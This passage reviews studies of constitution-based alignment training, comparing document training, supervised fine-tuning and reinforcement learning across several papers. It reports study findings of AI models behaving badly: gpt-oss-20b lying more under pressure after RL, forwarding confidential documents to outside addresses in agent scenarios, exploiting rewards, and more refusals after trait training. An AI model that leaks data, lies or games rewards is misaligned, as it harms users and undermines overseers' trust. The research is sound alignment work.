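| Advice to users, with the final rewrite (3 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

Removing the rewrite raised misalignment from about 1% to 19%, almost the level before training. Removing the step that improved the user's message raised it only to 2%, an increase that could be due to chance.

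The size of this effect is surprising, because revising an already harmless answer had changed little in 2022. In the newer dataset, Claude had written the first answer with the constitution's guidance, so it was probably acceptable before the rewrite. However, the 2022 project used preference models to score the revised texts, whereas Kutasov and colleagues tested how a model behaved after being trained on the rewritten answers. Two answers that look equally harmless may still affect a model differently in training, especially if only one includes reasons. The rewrite also used a section of the constitution that suited the conversation, which avoids the mismatches that randomly chosen principles had produced.

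The researchers also tried selecting the supervised answers with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training, the kind of model that would supply the reward in a reinforcement-learning stage. This worked even worse than selecting them with a prompted language model. They thought the preference model was poorly calibrated on how an AI should act in such situations. Reinforcement learning against the same preference model would probably have had the same weakness, however good the supervised model it started from.

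Kutasov and colleagues mostly used supervised fine-tuning because it let them test many versions of a dataset quickly. They reported seeing similar effects when they used the same prompts for reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. So for this kind of behaviour, the choice of situations and the quality of the target or reward may matter more than the choice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

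### Four starting points for harmlessness training

To test whether the gains last, the researchers prepared four snapshots of a model in Anthropic's smaller Haiku class and ran reinforcement learning on each in environments that target harmlessness.

| Snapshot | Documents about the constitution | Supervised data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (baseline) | No | Generic conversations and agent tasks, mostly mathematics, coding and other harmless uses |
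| 2 | Yes | The same generic data |
| 3 | Yes | High-quality answers focused on harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality answers to questions about the model's values and beliefs |

During the reinforcement learning runs, the researchers tested the models on the misalignment scenarios, on questions about the constitution and with an automated alignment assessment. The gains from the documents and the high-quality answers persisted throughout, and alignment also improved during the runs, even in the baseline. The researchers concluded that the earlier training "interacts positively with RL" and gives a better final model.

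This fits the theory for putting the supervised stage first. It is better evidence than the 2022 paper provided because models with different preparation went through the same second stage. Comparing snapshots 3 and 4 with snapshot 2 also isolates the effect of better supervised answers, but only in models that had already learned from the documents, because no snapshot had the high-quality answers without the documents.

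The experiment is a fairly gentle test of persistence because the environments rewarded harmlessness, so reinforcement learning and the supervised data encouraged much the same behaviour. A production model also goes through long reinforcement learning on coding and other tasks, where the reward may be unrelated to the constitution or conflict with it. Even in this favourable case, Kutasov and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the models' factual recall of the constitution without raising their scores on open-ended questions about alignment, and they could not explain why.

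The prompts used in reinforcement learning also affected the result. In a separate experiment, the researchers started from a supervised version of the model underlying Claude Sonnet 4 and trained it on harmful requests in plain conversations. They then replaced some of these conversations with versions that had more varied system instructions and descriptions of software tools. The user's request stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering it. With the varied versions, the model's behaviour in the misalignment scenarios improved at a slightly but significantly faster rate.

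Kutasov and colleagues wrote that their methods "are not a replacement for good RL training". They did not expect training on documents and supervised answers to stop a model from learning to exploit its reward in environments that encourage this. A developer would still have to make the rewards consistent with the constitution.

### Stage-by-stage results for gpt-oss-20b

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran all three stages on gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, and measured the model after each one. They used three versions of a constitution, which had the same five rules but gave different reasons for them, or none. Three of the rules were about avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. The other two were preferences for six listed cheeses and for America. They were included because the original model showed neither preference, which made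 it easy to see whether training worked.

The researchers first trained the model on 25 million tokens of documents about the constitution. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 2,052 questions to which a rule applied and about 3,000 mathematics and coding problems. gpt-oss-20b had answered the 2,052 questions with the constitution in its instructions. Judges removed answers that broke a rule. The last stage was 60 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each final answer and gave a reward of 1 if the answer broke no rule and helped the user, and 0 otherwise. Answers to mathematics and coding problems also had to be correct.

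The clearest stage-by-stage figures for the preferences come from a control model whose constitution left out the rule against harm. The harm test used 313 harmful requests disguised as math problems, because the original model already refused the undisguised ones.

| Measure | Original model | After documents and SFT | After RL as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the listed cheese, control model | Rarely | 97.8% | 100% |
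| Chose the American company, control model | Rarely | 69.2% | 98.2% |
| Harmful answers, control model | 8.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmful answers, each of the three main models | 8.1% | At most 1.4% | At most 1.4% |

The model had almost fully learned the cheese preference in supervised training, so reinforcement learning added little. The preference for America was less consistent after supervised training, and reinforcement learning raised it by 29 percentage points. The two preferences possibly differed because the constitution names all 12 cheeses in the test, whereas the model has to apply the preference for America to companies that the constitution never mentions. After reinforcement learning, the three main models also chose the listed cheese and the American company almost every time.

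The earlier stages produced nearly all the improvement on harm. The control model improved as much as the others, so the rule against harm cannot be the main cause. The supervised data may have taught the model to consider its rules before answering, whatever those rules were, but the experiment did not test this.

Scores for scientific knowledge and for following instructions fell after the document stage, but reinforcement learning also brought them back to near their original level. The mixture of prompts probably helped, since each step contained 16 questions about the constitution and 40 ordinary prompts on mathematics, coding and general conversation.

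By contrast, reinforcement learning reversed most of the earlier gain in honesty. MASK tests whether a model will state something it believes to be false when pressured. On its factual questions, the models lied less often after training on the documents and supervised fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the rate returned close to its starting level, at 18.6% for the model whose constitution simply assigned the rules and 18.2% for the model whose constitution justified them by American interests.

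Lying increased after reinforcement learning even though honesty was one of the five rules that the judge enforced. The prompt used to generate training questions favoured ordinary, useful requests over obvious tests of alignment, so the reward may seldom have penalised lying under pressure. That could explain why reinforcement learning failed to preserve the gain from supervised training, but not why lying increased. Rewarded answers also had to help the user, which may have made the models more willing to go along with what someone wanted.

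Misbehaviour in agent scenarios also became more common. The original model took harmful actions in 2.4% of runs. After all three stages, the figure was 9.6% for the model with assigned rules, 6.5% for the one with no reasons and 3.7% for the one with American interests, though the last increase could be due to chance. None of the models blackmailed anyone, but in the printed examples the trained models forwarded confidential documents to an outside address. These figures do not show which stage was responsible.

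After reinforcement learning, a judge flagged between 15.0% and 40.5% of answers to open-ended questions as subtly misaligned, compared with 1.0% for the original model. In the model with the highest rate, 74 of the 81 flagged answers were politically sensitive, and the researchers found the judge too strict about pro-American opinions. The constitution asked for those opinions, so much of the increase reflects successful training on a partisan rule.

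Khursheed and colleagues found that later reinforcement learning weakened some of the effects of the earlier training when it rewarded behaviour that broke the rules. They also cite a March 2026 OpenAI study, *How Far Does Alignment Midtraining Generalize?*, in which further training for capabilities removed some of the effects of document training. How much of the earlier training persists therefore depends on what the later stage rewards.

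The experiment covers a single model, with one run of the three stages for each constitution, so small differences between the constitutions' results are weak evidence. It also doesn't show how much of the final improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, because the original gpt-oss-20b wrote the supervised answers while the much more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the reward. Sharma and colleagues' results on stronger teachers suggest that supervised answers from Claude might have brought the preference for America close to 98% without a further stage.

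### Preference training before supervised fine-tuning

A supervised stage can also come second. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to adopt such characters as a humorous, a loving or a sarcastic one. Each constitution was a list of about ten first-person statements. One character, devoted to human flourishing, drew on Anthropic's earlier principle of doing what is best for humanity.

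The researchers began with DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its instructions, and the model in training answered the same prompts without it. The larger model's answer always counted as the preferred one, so no judge compared the two. The researchers also added a small imitation term to the DPO loss, which directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

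The model trained with DPO then generated the data for the supervised stage. The data consisted of 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these texts, hoping to add character details that the constitution leaves out.

Researchers tested how firmly a model held its character by starting a conversation with an answer from the original, untrained model and then asking the trained model to continue. A classifier predicted the intended character from the continuation. Its F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its identifications that are right. A language model also judged which version's answers were more coherent.

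| Model | F1 after DPO only | F1 after DPO and SFT | Coherence wins for DPO and SFT over DPO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 87.9% |

The supervised stage improved every result, even though the model wrote its own training data without a stronger teacher. An improvement after a second stage is therefore not, on its own, evidence for reinforcement learning.

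Maiya and colleagues did not test supervised fine-tuning without DPO, or the two stages in the usual order, so their results don't establish which order is better. GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher for DPO and the judge of coherence, although this doesn't obviously favour the version with the extra supervised stage. The tests measure how consistently a model plays a character, which matters less for safety than whether it behaves well, and the method also worked for a deliberately malicious character.

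### Separating the reward from the prompts

The 2022 comparison could not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of nearly a million additional prompts. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI separated the two in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They defined 15 beneficial traits, including honesty, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested each trait in fields such as health, law and business, along with criteria for judging the answers.

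The researchers replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement-learning mixture with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. They trained a baseline model on the standard mixture with the same amount of computation. The trait-trained model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of alignment, safety and benefit to users, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It improved significantly on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on three.

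As a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model trained with the trait reward improved significantly on seven. The trait reward therefore caused the gains, since exposure to the situations alone was not enough. This makes it more plausible that the AI comparisons, and not just the extra prompts, produced much of RL-CAI's gain in harmlessness.

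The gains also extended beyond the training topics. A model whose special conversations were all about health outperformed the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and reward exploitation in coding.

Part of the change was greater caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Many of those prompts call for a refusal, but refusals in everyday conversations also rose, from 1.5% to 2.7%. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only prompts that both models had answered, so refusals do not explain the whole improvement.

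The researchers also fine-tuned models on bad medical advice to test how well good behaviour lasts. On three broader tests of alignment, scores fell by 0.27 to 0.46 points in a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, and by only 0.07 to 0.16 in the trait-trained model. Reinforcement learning appears to have made good behaviour more durable. But without a comparison model trained by reinforcement learning on a different reward, the researchers could not tell whether the trait reward was responsible or whether any long reinforcement learning run would have had the same effect.

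The main comparison was between two kinds of reinforcement learning, and it included no model trained on well-written answers to the same conversations. Kutasov and colleagues report that supervised and reinforcement training on the same prompts had similar effects, which suggests that such a model might have gained much of the same benefit. However, nobody has published figures for that comparison.
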